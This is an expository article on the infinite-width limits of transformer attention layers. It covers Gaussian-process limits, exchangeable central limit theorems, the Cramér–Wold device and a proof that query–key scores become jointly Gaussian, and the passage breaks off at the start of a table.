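# Infinite-width limits of attention networks: Gaussian dot products, exchangeable central limit theorems and tensor programs

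## Attention layers with random weights and what a width limit is

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, uses attention to move information between the parts of a text. It compares every part with every other part, turns the comparisons into weights, and mixes the parts in those proportions. Before training, the numbers that govern the comparisons are random. An infinite-width limit describes how such a random network behaves as the number of entries in its internal vectors grows to infinity while the text and the number of layers stay fixed.

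Theorists take this limit because finite random networks are hard to analyse exactly, and wide ones often behave much like their limit. The limit is also a starting point for studying trained networks. For instance, *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) takes both the width and the number of attention heads to infinity, then bounds how much computation a task can require if such a network is to learn it in a form that carries over to longer inputs. For inputs of length T, the bound is slightly above T³ steps, or T² under a further assumption about how finite networks approach the limit. Such arguments require knowing what the limit is, and theorists took longer to find it for attention than for simpler layers.

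### The attention layer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the attention formulas that the theory studies. A text enters as s tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network represents token i as a vector x_i of n numbers. The number n is the width. Three weight matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value:

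q_i = W^Q x_i,  k_i = W^K x_i,  v_i = W^V x_i.

Queries and keys have d_h coordinates each, and d_h is the head dimension. To compare token i with token j, the layer multiplies the matching coordinates of q_i and k_j, adds up the products and rescales the sum. The result is the score:

p_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d_h.

A function named softmax then converts the s scores of token i into positive numbers that sum to one, the attention weights:

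A_ij = exp(p_ij) / (exp(p_i1) + … + exp(p_is)).

Only differences between scores matter here. If a text has two tokens and one score exceeds the other by 2, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12; if all scores are equal, every token gets weight 1/s. The attention weights mix the values into

o_i = A_i1 v_1 + … + A_is v_s.

All of this makes up one head. A layer usually runs H heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and an output matrix for each head brings the results back to n coordinates:

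y_i = W^(O,1) o_i^(1) + … + W^(O,H) o_i^(H).

In the last step, Vaswani and colleagues join the head outputs end to end and multiply by a single matrix. This is equivalent because the matrices W^(O,a) are the blocks of that matrix. Their base model had width 512 and 8 heads of dimension 64. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 96 heads of dimension 128 (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025, *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*). Theorems often set d_h equal to n, which makes every matrix square and simplifies the notation.

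### Random weights and their scale

The usual initialization draws each entry of a weight matrix independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/n, where n is the dimension of the vector that the matrix multiplies. For an output matrix acting on a head of dimension d_h, the variance is therefore σ²/d_h. Every probability in the theory is over random draws of these weights, with the input text held fixed.

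The division by n keeps the coordinates at a stable size. Coordinate α of the product Wx is a sum of n terms,

(Wx)_α = W_α1 x_1 + … + W_αn x_n,

where x_1, …, x_n are for the moment the coordinates of a single vector x. With x held fixed, this is a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

(σ²/n)(x_1² + … + x_n²).

That is σ² times the average squared coordinate of x. If the coordinates of x are of ordinary size, the coordinates of Wx are too, at any width. Setting σ = 1 keeps their typical size the same from one multiplication to the next.

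Without the division, each multiplication would enlarge the coordinates by a factor of about √n. At width 512 that factor is 22.6, and ten multiplications would enlarge the coordinates by a factor of about 35 trillion. Dividing by n² instead would shrink them just as fast.

### Dividing by n and dividing by √n

Let S_n be the sum of n independent random terms with the same distribution, mean zero and variance τ². Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum typically grows more slowly than n. Its variance is nτ², so its typical size (the standard deviation) is τ√n. For fair coin tosses that count +1 for heads and −1 for tails, τ is 1 and the typical sizes are as follows.

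| Number of terms n | Typical size of S_n | Typical size of S_n / n | Typical size of S_n / √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

By the law of large numbers, S_n/n approaches the mean of a single term, here zero, so its randomness disappears in the limit. Dividing by √n instead keeps the randomness. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of S_n/√n approaches a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², whatever the distribution of the single terms, provided their variance is finite.

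Both kinds of sum occur in an attention layer. The dot product of two token vectors, x_i · x_j, is usually a sum of terms with nonzero mean; when i = j, the terms are squares. It should be divided by n, because it would diverge if divided by √n. The theory assumes that (x_i · x_j)/n converges to a constant, K_ij, which measures how similar the two tokens are.

The dot product of a query and a key behaves differently, because W^Q and W^K are independent. With the tokens fixed, coordinate α of q_i and coordinate α of k_j are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Their product also has mean zero, and its variance tends to σ_Q² σ_K² K_ii K_jj, where σ_Q² and σ_K² are the variance constants of the two matrices. Adding n such products and dividing by √n therefore gives a score that is random at every width. Dividing by n instead sends every score to zero, so the softmax weighs all tokens equally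 in the limit.

Vaswani and colleagues divided dot products by √d_h because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_h, and dividing by √d_h reduces this to 1. Their head dimension was 64, so the divisor was 8. Dividing by √n and dividing by n already give plainly different results at moderate widths. Sakai and colleagues simulated a layer at n = 256, with variances chosen so that the limiting score has standard deviation 1. The scores divided by √n spread out as the limit predicts, while those divided by n clustered around zero, with a theoretical standard deviation of 1/16.

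### Convergence in distribution and Gaussian processes

A random limit needs its own definition of convergence. Random quantities X_n converge in distribution to X when the expected value of f(X_n) approaches that of f(X) for every bounded continuous function f. If X is Gaussian, this is equivalent to the probability that X_n lies in any given interval approaching the probability that X does. Individual draws need not converge. As terms are added to the sum S_n, the value of S_n/√n keeps fluctuating, but a histogram of it over many repetitions approaches a fixed shape.

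The covariance of two random quantities X and Y is the average product of their deviations from their means. A random vector is jointly Gaussian when every fixed linear combination of its coordinates is Gaussian. Its means and covariances then determine its whole distribution, so jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent. Zero covariance does not imply independence in general. For example, multiplying two independent mean-zero Gaussians by the same random positive factor gives products that still have zero covariance but are dependent, because a very large value of one makes a large value of the other more likely.

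A Gaussian process extends the idea from vectors to functions. Williams's *Computing with infinite networks* defines it as a collection of random variables, one for each possible input, such that any finite set of them is jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and its kernel, which gives the covariance at each pair of inputs, specify it completely. With a single random matrix W, for example, coordinate α of Wx is a Gaussian process in x with mean zero and kernel σ²(x · x′)/n, and different coordinates are independent copies of it.

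### From one hidden layer to deep networks

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, found the first Gaussian limit of a neural network in the mid-1990s. Neal was studying Bayesian networks, where a distribution over the weights stands for what one believes before seeing data, and wanted to know what that distribution implies about the function the network computes. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units,

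f(x) = b + v_1 φ(u_1 · x) + … + v_n φ(u_n · x),

where φ is a fixed nonlinear function and all weights are independent with mean zero. Let b have variance σ_b² and each v_j variance ω²/n. The n terms are independent, because each unit has its own weights, and identically distributed. So long as their variance is finite, the central limit theorem makes f(x) Gaussian as n grows, and its version for vectors does the same for the values of f at any finite set of inputs. The limit is a Gaussian process with kernel

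K(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[φ(u · x) φ(u · x′)].

Neal proved that the process exists without calculating this expectation. Williams calculated it for two choices of φ. When φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve, and the inputs are far from the origin, the expectation is close to 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. This formula gives 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0 for inputs at right angles and −1 for inputs in opposite directions. In a small experiment, finite networks needed hundreds of hidden units to predict as well as the process, though ten were sometimes enough.

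The Gaussian limit depends on the assumption that the weights have finite variance. In a lecture, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), Neal pointed out that in this limit every weight v_j shrinks to zero, so no hidden unit matters on its own. Weights drawn from heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Cauchy, lead to non-Gaussian limits in which some individual units keep a noticeable effect.

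Deeper networks raise a difficulty, since the units of a second hidden layer all read the same random first layer and are not independent at finite width. Hazan and Jaakkola showed in 2015 what happens if the layer below is already exactly Gaussian: the next one becomes Gaussian in the limit, with a kernel computed from the previous kernel. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, turned this into a recursion for any depth. Their main argument takes the layers to infinite width one after another, so that each layer reads a finished Gaussian process. With z and z′ denoting the values of one unit in layer l − 1 at the inputs x and x′, the step is

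K^l(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z′)],

where z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by K^(l−1), and σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of weights and biases.

All layers of a real network have finite width, and the speed at which one layer approaches its limit might affect the next. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved convergence when all hidden layers widen at once, each at its own rate. They considered a countable set of inputs and required the nonlinearity φ to satisfy |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, as the common nonlinearities do. Their proof replaces independence with exchangeability, the weaker property that reordering the units does not change their joint distribution.

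Experiments at the time suggested that the limit described finite networks fairly well. Lee and colleagues found that on two standard image datasets, the accuracy of trained networks approached that of the Gaussian process as width increased. Matthews and colleagues compared finite Bayesian networks with the corresponding Gaussian process on six datasets and saw close agreement on five, although the demanding computation limited them to small networks and datasets. By 2018, researchers had extended the limit to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) then introduced tensor programs, a general method for computing such limits from a line-by-line description of the network.

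### Why attention did not fit

These proofs all use the fact that the randomness in a wide layer averages out. Consider two outputs of a fully connected network, computed from the same n hidden units. With the hidden units held fixed, the outputs are independent Gaussians whose variance is, apart from the constant bias term, an average over the n units. As n grows, this average converges to a constant by the law of large numbers. The outputs depend on each other only through this shared variance, so they become independent in the limit.

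The outputs of an attention layer also share an s × s table of scores, where s is the length of the text. Widening the network adds terms to the sum inside each score but adds no scores to the table, so the randomness of the scores does not average out. When the scores are divided by √n, they remain random as the network widens, and so do the attention weights. For example, if a token's two scores in a two-token text differ by 2, its attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12 whether the width is 64 or 64 million. Every coordinate of a head's output uses the same random weights, so the coordinates need not be independent even though their covariance is zero, as with the two Gaussians multiplied by a common random factor.

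*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason neither standard proof technique carries over directly. Arguments from exchangeability require certain averages of the outputs to behave as if the coordinates were independent. Arguments that hold the earlier layers fixed, including those behind tensor programs, require the covariance of each output coordinate to converge to a constant, but with random attention weights its limit is random. In the paper's simulation at width 1,000, the output of a single head was visibly non-Gaussian. Sakai and colleagues later proved that with standard scaling and a fixed number of heads, the limit is Gaussian only conditional on the scores.

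## Central limit theorems for exchangeable variables, and the Cramér–Wold device

The ordinary central limit theorem covers sums of independent terms, but the units of a deep layer depend on one another through the random layers below them. This dependence is symmetric, in that relabelling the units leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Probabilists worked out in the 1950s when a sum of such variables is still Gaussian in the limit. Their theorem applies to one sum at a time, and an older result by Cramér and Wold extends it to many sums at once.

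### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Random variables X_1, X_2, … are exchangeable when reordering any finite number of them leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent variables with a common distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables can also be dependent. Suppose we pick one of two coins at random, where one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and toss it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many heads it contains. Each toss on its own has a 50% chance of heads, but after one head the chance of a second is 82%, because the first makes it more likely that we picked the 90% coin.

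For anyone who knows which coin is in use, the tosses are independent. De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. There is a random probability distribution F such that, given F, the variables are independent draws from F. Blum, Chernoff and colleagues (1958), in *Central Limit Theorems for Interchangeable Processes*, write this as

P(B) = ∫ P_F(B) dμ(F).

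Here B is any event concerning the sequence, P_F(B) is its probability when the variables are independent draws from F, and μ is the distribution of F itself. In the coin example, μ gives probability 1/2 to each coin.

The terms of an infinite exchangeable sequence therefore cannot have negative covariance. Let m(F) be the mean of F, and let the variables have mean zero overall. Given F, the expected value of X_1 X_2 is m(F)², so E[X_1 X_2] = E[m(F)²] ≥ 0.

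Finite exchangeable sequences can break this rule. If X_1 is +1 or −1 with equal probability and X_2 = −X_1, swapping the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged, yet their covariance is −1. De Finetti's theorem therefore fails for finite sequences, although it holds approximately for a small part of a long one. Diaconis and Freedman proved this approximation in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980) by comparing two ways of drawing from an urn. Given the n values but not their order, an exchangeable sequence is a random draw of those values without replacement. Drawing with replacement gives independent variables, and over the first k draws the two procedures differ only if some value is drawn twice. Replacing the first k of n exchangeable variables with a suitable mixture of independent ones thus changes the probability of any event by at most k(k − 1)/n. For 10 variables out of a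 million, that is less than 0.0001. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis review such results in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) and add two tight bounds for vectors with values in any space.

A central limit theorem concerns the sum of all n variables, so k = n. The urn bound then exceeds 1 and gives no information, which is why the 1958 theorem assumes an infinite sequence.

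### The theorem of 1958

Blum and Rosenblatt had been studying these sums separately from Chernoff and Teicher, and the two pairs combined their papers when they saw how far the results overlapped. They first took a single infinite exchangeable sequence with mean zero and variance one. Writing S_n for X_1 + … + X_n, they proved that S_n/√n converges in distribution to a standard Gaussian if and only if

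E[X_1 X_2] = 0 and E[X_1² X_2²] = 1.

In other words, the terms must be uncorrelated, and so must their squares. By de Finetti's theorem, this holds exactly when F almost surely has mean zero and variance one.

The terms can still be dependent. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they are all random signs ±1 or all standard Gaussians. If X_1 = 1, then X_2 must also be a sign. The Gaussian limit still holds, because the mean is zero and the variance one in both cases. If F is always Gaussian, however, its mean and variance determine it, so the two conditions fix F and the terms are independent.

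Applying the exchangeable central limit theorem to neural networks requires a version in which the whole sequence changes with n. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains that, after the first hidden layer, the inputs to a layer's units become independent only in the wide limit. Each width therefore has its own exchangeable sequence, with its own degree of dependence.

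For each n, let X_1, X_2, … be an infinite exchangeable sequence with mean zero, variance σ_n² and a finite third absolute moment. The distribution may change with n, but σ_n² must converge to a limit σ∗². Suppose that

(a) E[X_1 X_2] = o(1/n),

(b) E[X_1² X_2²] → σ∗⁴,

(c) E|X_1|³ = o(√n).

Then S_n/√n converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ∗², or to zero if σ∗² = 0. Here o(1/n) means a quantity that tends to zero when multiplied by n, and o(√n) means one that tends to zero when divided by √n.

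Blum and colleagues proved the theorem for variance exactly one. Matthews and colleagues adapted it to a converging variance by dividing the terms by σ_n, and treated the case σ∗² = 0 separately.

### Why the three conditions suffice

The proof works by conditioning on F, the random distribution that de Finetti's theorem gives for each n. Given F, the terms are independent, and the ordinary central limit theorem almost applies. The proof must still show that the mean, variance and shape of F do not prevent convergence to the limit.

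Given F, the scaled sum S_n/√n has mean √n m(F). The expected square of this conditional mean is n E[m(F)²] = n E[X_1 X_2], which tends to zero by condition (a), so the conditional mean converges to zero in mean square.

For the variance, let q(F) be the expected value of X_1² given F. Its average over F is σ_n², and the average of its square is E[X_1² X_2²], because X_1 and X_2 are independent given F. The variance of q(F) is therefore

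E[X_1² X_2²] − σ_n⁴,

which tends to zero by condition (b). So q(F) approaches the constant σ∗². Since m(F)² tends to zero, the variance of F, which is q(F) − m(F)², approaches σ∗² as well.

The last step uses the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of the Gaussian approximation for independent terms. If each term has variance v and its distance from the mean has third absolute moment r, the error in the probability that the standardised sum lies below any given value is at most

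C r / (v^(3/2) √n),

where C is a universal constant. Condition (c) keeps r below any fixed multiple of √n with probability tending to one, so the bound tends to zero when σ∗² is positive. The conditional probabilities that S_n/√n lies below a given value thus approach the Gaussian one, and averaging them over F proves the theorem. If σ∗² = 0, no Gaussian approximation is needed, because the variance of S_n/√n is σ_n² + (n − 1) E[X_1 X_2] and tends to zero.

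The same idea also applies to non-Gaussian limits. According to a lemma in *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021), exchangeable sequences converge to independent draws from a fixed distribution exactly when the random distribution F converges to that fixed distribution. With heavy-tailed weights, the fixed distribution there is a stable law, one of a family that includes the Gaussian and distributions with infinite variance.

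### Cases that break the conditions

In the table below, Z_1, Z_2, … are standard Gaussians and Z̄ is the average of the first n. T is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and R is a positive random variable with E[R²] = 1, a finite fourth moment and nonzero variance. T, R and all the Z_i are mutually independent. The three middle columns give limits as n → ∞.

| Term X_i | n E[X_1 X_2] | E[X_1² X_2²] | Third absolute moment / √n | Limit of S_n/√n |
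|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value needed for σ∗² = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Standard Gaussian |
| Z_i − Z̄ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z_i + T/√n | 1 | 1 | 0 | Gaussian plus T |
| R Z_i | 0 | E[R⁴] > 1 | 0 | R times a Gaussian |
| ±√n with total probability 1/n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Difference of two Poisson variables |
| Z_i − Z̄ + T/√n | 0 | 1 | 0 | T |

Subtracting the sample mean gives every pair of terms a covariance of −1/n. Each of the n terms is paired with n − 1 others, so these small covariances together contribute −(n − 1)/n to the variance of S_n/√n. This exactly cancels the contribution of the terms' own variances, and S_n is zero for every n.

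This example exists only as a finite row, since an infinite exchangeable sequence cannot have negative covariance. Adding the same small shift T/√n to all terms breaks condition (a) in an infinite sequence. The n shifts add up to √n T, so S_n/√n is a standard Gaussian plus T, which is distributed as an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at −1 and 1. Blum and colleagues proved more generally that if √n m(F) converges in distribution to some random variable and conditions (b) and (c) hold with variance one, the limit is a standard Gaussian plus an independent copy of that variable. If the terms instead have a fixed positive covariance ρ, the variance of S_n/√n is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which diverges. If the terms are jointly Gaussian, dividing their sum by n instead of √n gives a Gaussian limit with variance ρ.

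Multiplying all terms by one shared random factor R leaves them uncorrelated but correlates their squares. The scaled sum is R times a standard Gaussian at every n, so adding more terms does not bring it closer to a Gaussian. The sum is Gaussian given R, but its overall distribution is a non-Gaussian scale mixture of Gaussians. Suppose R² is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability. The variance is still 1, but values beyond ±3 occur about 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a standard Gaussian.

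*Convergence of neural networks to Gaussian mixture distribution* (2022) proves a limit of this kind for random networks, using exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem. The paper also gives a condition under which the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian, but its experiments suggest networks rarely meet it. Condition (b) is also the obstacle Hron and colleagues identified for attention outputs, whose coordinates share the same random attention weights.

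Condition (c) can fail even for independent terms. Let each term be √n with probability 1/(2n), −√n with the same probability, and 0 otherwise. Each term has variance 1, and S_n/√n is the number of positive terms minus the number of negative terms. Each of these numbers approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2, as counts of rare events in many trials usually do. The limit of S_n/√n is therefore always an integer, and it is zero about 47% of the time.

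Blum and colleagues noted that the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They added that none can be weakened much, because for each one there is an exchangeable process that narrowly violates it, meets the other two and has no standard Gaussian limit.

The last row of the table shows why the theorem needs an infinite sequence. Subtracting the sample mean contributes −1/n to the covariance and the shared shift contributes 1/n, so the covariance is zero. All three conditions hold, yet S_n/√n equals T, a random sign, at every n. The theorem does not apply because the n terms cannot be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence. Sakai and colleagues state their version for only n exchangeable variables, so this example contradicts it. They can still apply the theorem to attention scores, because their terms are independent and identically distributed given the input vectors,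 so the sequence can be extended indefinitely.

Chernoff and Teicher (1958), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sums of Interchangeable Random Variables*, studied finite rows of exchangeable variables that need not extend to infinite sequences. They gave conditions for partial sums to have a Gaussian limit when the row's total is not random, as with the ranks of a sample. They left open the case of rows that neither have a fixed total nor extend to an infinite sequence.

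### From single sums to vectors

The 1958 theorem concerns a single sum, but a layer produces many numbers at once. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that random vectors Y_n converge in distribution to Y exactly when, for every fixed vector t, the single number t · Y_n converges in distribution to t · Y. This result, called the Cramér–Wold device, reduces convergence of random vectors to convergence of single random numbers.

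It follows from the properties of the characteristic function of a random vector,

ψ_Y(t) = E[cos(t · Y)] + i E[sin(t · Y)],

where i is the imaginary unit. This function determines the distribution of Y, and random vectors converge in distribution to Y exactly when their characteristic functions converge to ψ_Y(t) at every t. For a given t, the formula involves Y only through the number t · Y. If t · Y_n converges in distribution to t · Y, the expected cosine and sine converge too, because both functions are bounded and continuous. When this holds for every t, the vectors converge. Conversely, if the vectors converge, so does every t · Y_n, since t · y is a continuous function of y.

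To prove a jointly Gaussian limit with mean zero, it is therefore enough to show that every fixed combination of the coordinates becomes Gaussian with the right variance. For two coordinates with limiting variances Σ_11 and Σ_22 and covariance Σ_12, that variance is

t_1² Σ_11 + 2 t_1 t_2 Σ_12 + t_2² Σ_22.

A random vector can have Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates without being jointly Gaussian. Let Z be a standard Gaussian and ε an independent random sign. By symmetry, εZ is also a standard Gaussian, and its covariance with Z is E[ε] E[Z²] = 0. But the sum Z + εZ has variance 2 and equals 0 whenever ε = −1, which happens half the time. No Gaussian with positive variance takes a single value with probability 1/2, so the pair is not jointly Gaussian. Its coordinates are also dependent, because they always have the same absolute value.

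In an attention layer, this difference would affect the weights. If Z and εZ were the scores of one token in a two-token text, the two attention weights would be equal half the time, whereas independent Gaussian scores almost never give equal weights. A limit theorem for attention must therefore cover all scores jointly, so its proof applies the 1958 theorem to arbitrary linear combinations of them.

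### The proof for deep fully connected networks

Matthews and colleagues combined the two tools to prove the Gaussian process limit for networks whose hidden layers all widen together. Their proof goes through the network layer by layer, starting from the input. The first hidden layer is exactly Gaussian at every width, because the input is fixed. The step from one layer to the next assumes that the values z_j(x) of the units in a hidden layer, before the nonlinearity φ, converge jointly to Gaussians that are independent from unit to unit. Unit i of the next layer computes

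f_i(x) = b_i + (σ_w/√n) (ε_i1 φ(z_1(x)) + … + ε_in φ(z_n(x))),

where the ε_ij are independent standard Gaussians and b_i is a Gaussian bias.

By the Cramér–Wold device, it suffices to study fixed combinations of such values over finitely many units and inputs. Take one unit i and two inputs x and x′, and leave the bias aside for now. The combination with coefficients t and t′ is

(1/√n) (γ_1 + … + γ_n), with γ_j = σ_w ε_ij (t φ(z_j(x)) + t′ φ(z_j(x′))).

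The sum has one term γ_j for each of the n units in the hidden layer. Including more output units or inputs makes the formula for γ_j longer but doesn't change the number of terms.

These terms are exchangeable because, given the values in the layer before the hidden layer, each γ_j depends only on unit j's bias and the weights into and out of that unit. These parameters are independent and identically distributed across units. Without conditioning on the previous layer's values, the terms are dependent, because those values are random and every z_j has a larger variance when they are large. At finite width, the z_j therefore resemble the products R Z_i from the table, except that their shared scale approaches a constant as the network widens.

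De Finetti's theorem applies to infinite sequences, but a real layer has only n units. Matthews and colleagues therefore imagined infinitely many units in every layer, each of which takes input from only the first n units of the layer below. The added units do not affect the network's output, but they extend γ_1, …, γ_n to an infinite exchangeable sequence.

Condition (a) holds exactly because γ_1 and γ_2 have zero covariance, since they contain different outgoing weights, which are independent and have mean zero. For condition (c), the proof bounds the fourth moment of γ_1 by a constant that does not depend on the width. This uses the assumption that |φ(u)| is at most c + m|u| and a bound on the eighth moments of the z_j that carries over from layer to layer.

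Condition (b) takes the most work. With one input and t = 1,

E[γ_1² γ_2²] = σ_w⁴ E[φ(z_1)² φ(z_2)²].

By the assumption about the hidden layer, z_1 and z_2 become independent Gaussians in the limit. If the expectation on the right also converges, its limit is the product σ_w⁴ (E[φ(z)²])², which equals σ∗⁴. Convergence in distribution alone does not guarantee that the expectation converges. For example, a variable that equals √n and −√n with probability 1/(2n) each, and 0 otherwise, converges in distribution to zero, but its variance is 1 for every n. Uniform integrability, which follows from the bound on the eighth moments, rules out such cases.

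The theorem of 1958 then makes every combination Gaussian in the limit, with variance

σ∗² = σ_w² E[(t φ(z) + t′ φ(z′))²],

where z and z′ are the limiting values of one hidden unit at the two inputs. Adding the independent biases and applying the Cramér–Wold device gives a jointly Gaussian limit for the next layer, with the covariance that the kernel recursion predicts. The limits of different units have zero covariance and are therefore independent, so the argument can move on to the following layer.

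Layers may also widen at very different rates, for instance as n, n² and n³. The sum then has h(n) terms instead of n, where h is any strictly increasing integer-valued function. Matthews and colleagues extended the theorem to this case by using sums of independent Gaussians for the lengths that h skips, since these sums satisfy the conditions automatically. An earlier version of their paper covered only specific growth rates and the nonlinearity max(0, u).

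The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the authors measured the distance to the limit in simulations. They passed 10 random inputs through 2,000 random networks, compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process, and repeated this 20 times for each architecture. The distance shrank as the networks widened, but at equal width it was larger for deeper networks.

*Beyond IID weights* (2023) adapts the same exchangeable central limit theorem to sparse and low-rank weight matrices, whose entries are not all independent. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) derives the limit for deep networks by a different method and extends it to non-Gaussian weights.

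## Why query–key dot products become jointly Gaussian

As the width grows, the s² scores that one attention head computes for a text of s tokens converge in distribution to jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariance

Cov(p_ij, p_i′j′) = σ_Q² σ_K² K_ii′ K_jj′.

Hron and colleagues proved this in 2020 as a step towards the limit of layers with many heads. Sakai and colleagues proved it again for attention layers inside a tensor program, and the steps below follow their proof. Both proofs rely on the exchangeable central limit theorem and the Cramér–Wold device.

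### One sum over coordinates

To keep the notation light, let the head dimension equal the width n. The matrices W^Q and W^K have the usual Gaussian initialization and are independent of each other and of the tokens. The tokens may themselves be random, for instance because earlier layers produced them, but no coordinate of a token exceeds a constant B in absolute value. Let

K̂_ij = (x_i · x_j)/n

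be the similarity of two tokens at width n. It converges to K_ij with probability one by the master theorem, which is a law of large numbers for wide random networks. Since K̂_ij always lies between −B² and B², the expected value of any product of such similarities converges too.

Now choose a fixed number t_ij for each pair of tokens and let S be the sum of all the products t_ij p_ij. Each score is itself a sum over the n coordinates of a query and a key. Collecting everything that belongs to coordinate α gives

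S = (1/√n) (X_1 + … + X_n), with X_α = Σ_ij t_ij q_iα k_jα,

where q_iα and k_jα are coordinate α of the query q_i and of the key k_j. If S is the difference p_11 − p_12, for example, then X_α = q_1α (k_1α − k_2α).

### Checking the conditions

Most of the work consists of computing expectations with the tokens held fixed, which the notation E[ · | x] indicates. Given the tokens, the numbers q_1α, …, q_sα are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, as for any single random matrix, and

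E[q_iα q_i′α | x] = σ_Q² K̂_ii′.

For keys, the corresponding value is σ_K² K̂_jj′. Given the tokens, the queries and keys are independent because they come from different matrices.

Each X_α uses row α of W^Q and row α of W^K, and the rows are independent with a common distribution. Given the tokens, X_1, …, X_n are therefore independent and identically distributed, so they are exchangeable even without conditioning on the tokens. The theorem requires an infinite sequence, which we get by extending both matrices with further rows of the same kind.

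The mean of X_α is zero because each product q_iα k_jα has expectation E[q_iα | x] E[k_jα | x] = 0. For the variance, squaring X_α gives a sum over pairs of products, and the independence of queries and keys splits each expectation in two:

E[X_α² | x] = Σ t_ij t_i′j′ E[q_iα q_i′α | x] E[k_jα k_j′α | x] = σ_Q² σ_K² Σ t_ij t_i′j′ K̂_ii′ K̂_jj′.

The sums run over all i, j, i′ and j′. Call the right-hand side V̂. Averaging over the tokens and letting n grow replaces each K̂ by its limit K, so the variance of X_α converges to

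σ∗² = σ_Q² σ_K² Σ t_ij t_i′j′ K_ii′ K_jj′.

Given the tokens x, any two different terms X_α and X_β are independent and have mean zero. Hence E[X_α X_β | x] = 0, so the terms are uncorrelated at every width.

The squares are correlated at finite width because they share the random tokens. Given the tokens, the expectation of X_α² X_β² is V̂², a combination of products of four similarities, so its average converges to σ∗⁴. The condition holds because V̂ approaches a constant. If token similarities stayed random in the limit, V̂ would too, and the sum would be a scale mixture of Gaussians.

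That leaves the third moment. The fourth moment of a mean-zero Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so

E[(q_iα k_jα)⁴ | x] = 9 σ_Q⁴ σ_K⁴ K̂_ii² K̂_jj² ≤ 9 σ_Q⁴ σ_K⁴ B⁸.

Since X_α is a sum of s² such products with coefficients t_ij, the inequality between the fourth power of a sum and the sum of fourth powers gives

E[X_α⁴] ≤ 9 s⁶ σ_Q⁴ σ_K⁴ B⁸ Σ_ij t_ij⁴.

This bound does not depend on n. The third absolute moment is at most the fourth moment raised to the power 3/4, so it also stays bounded and vanishes when divided by √n. Sakai and colleagues get a similar bound by expanding the fourth power into products of eight matrix entries. Both arguments use the bound on the tokens only to control moments.

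All conditions of the exchangeable central limit theorem now hold, so S converges to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ∗². The coefficients t_ij were arbitrary, so by the Cramér–Wold device the scores converge jointly to a Gaussian vector.

### The covariance of two scores

The formula for σ∗² also contains the covariances. The variance of a combination of jointly Gaussian variables is the sum of t_ij t_i′j′ Cov(p_ij, p_i′j′) over all pairs of scores. Comparing coefficients gives the formula stated at the outset. Given the tokens, it even holds exactly at every width, with K̂ in place of K:

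E[p_ij p_i′j′ | x] = (1/n) Σ_α E[q_iα q_i′α | x] E[k_jα k_j′α | x] = σ_Q² σ_K² K̂_ii′ K̂_jj′.

The first factor compares the two tokens that supply the queries, and the second compares the two that supply the keys. Pairing each query token with the other score's key token instead would give K_ij′ K_ji′, making the variance of p_12 proportional to K_12². That variance would be zero for orthogonal tokens, even though the score between them varies. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, average over the two matrices directly and obtain the same query–query and key–key pairing.

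The product form makes the limit easy to simulate. Let K be the s × s matrix of limiting similarities, K^(1/2) its symmetric square root, and G an s × s table of independent standard Gaussians. Then the limiting table of scores has the same distribution as

σ_Q σ_K K^(1/2) G K^(1/2).

The formula also applies to scores from different texts, because the proof does not require the tokens to come from one text. One can list the tokens of both texts together and use the formula to compute the covariances. The theorem of Hron and colleagues covers any countable collection of texts in this way.

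Scores from different heads have zero covariance when the heads have independent query matrices, because the first factor is then an average of products of unrelated numbers. In the limit, these scores are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance makes them independent. This holds even if the heads share a key matrix, as in some transformers that reuse keys to save memory.

### A two-token example

For two tokens with K_11 = K_22 = 1 and K_12 = 0.5, and with σ_Q = σ_K = 1, the four scores have the following limiting covariances.

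| | p_11 | p_12 | p_21 | p_22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
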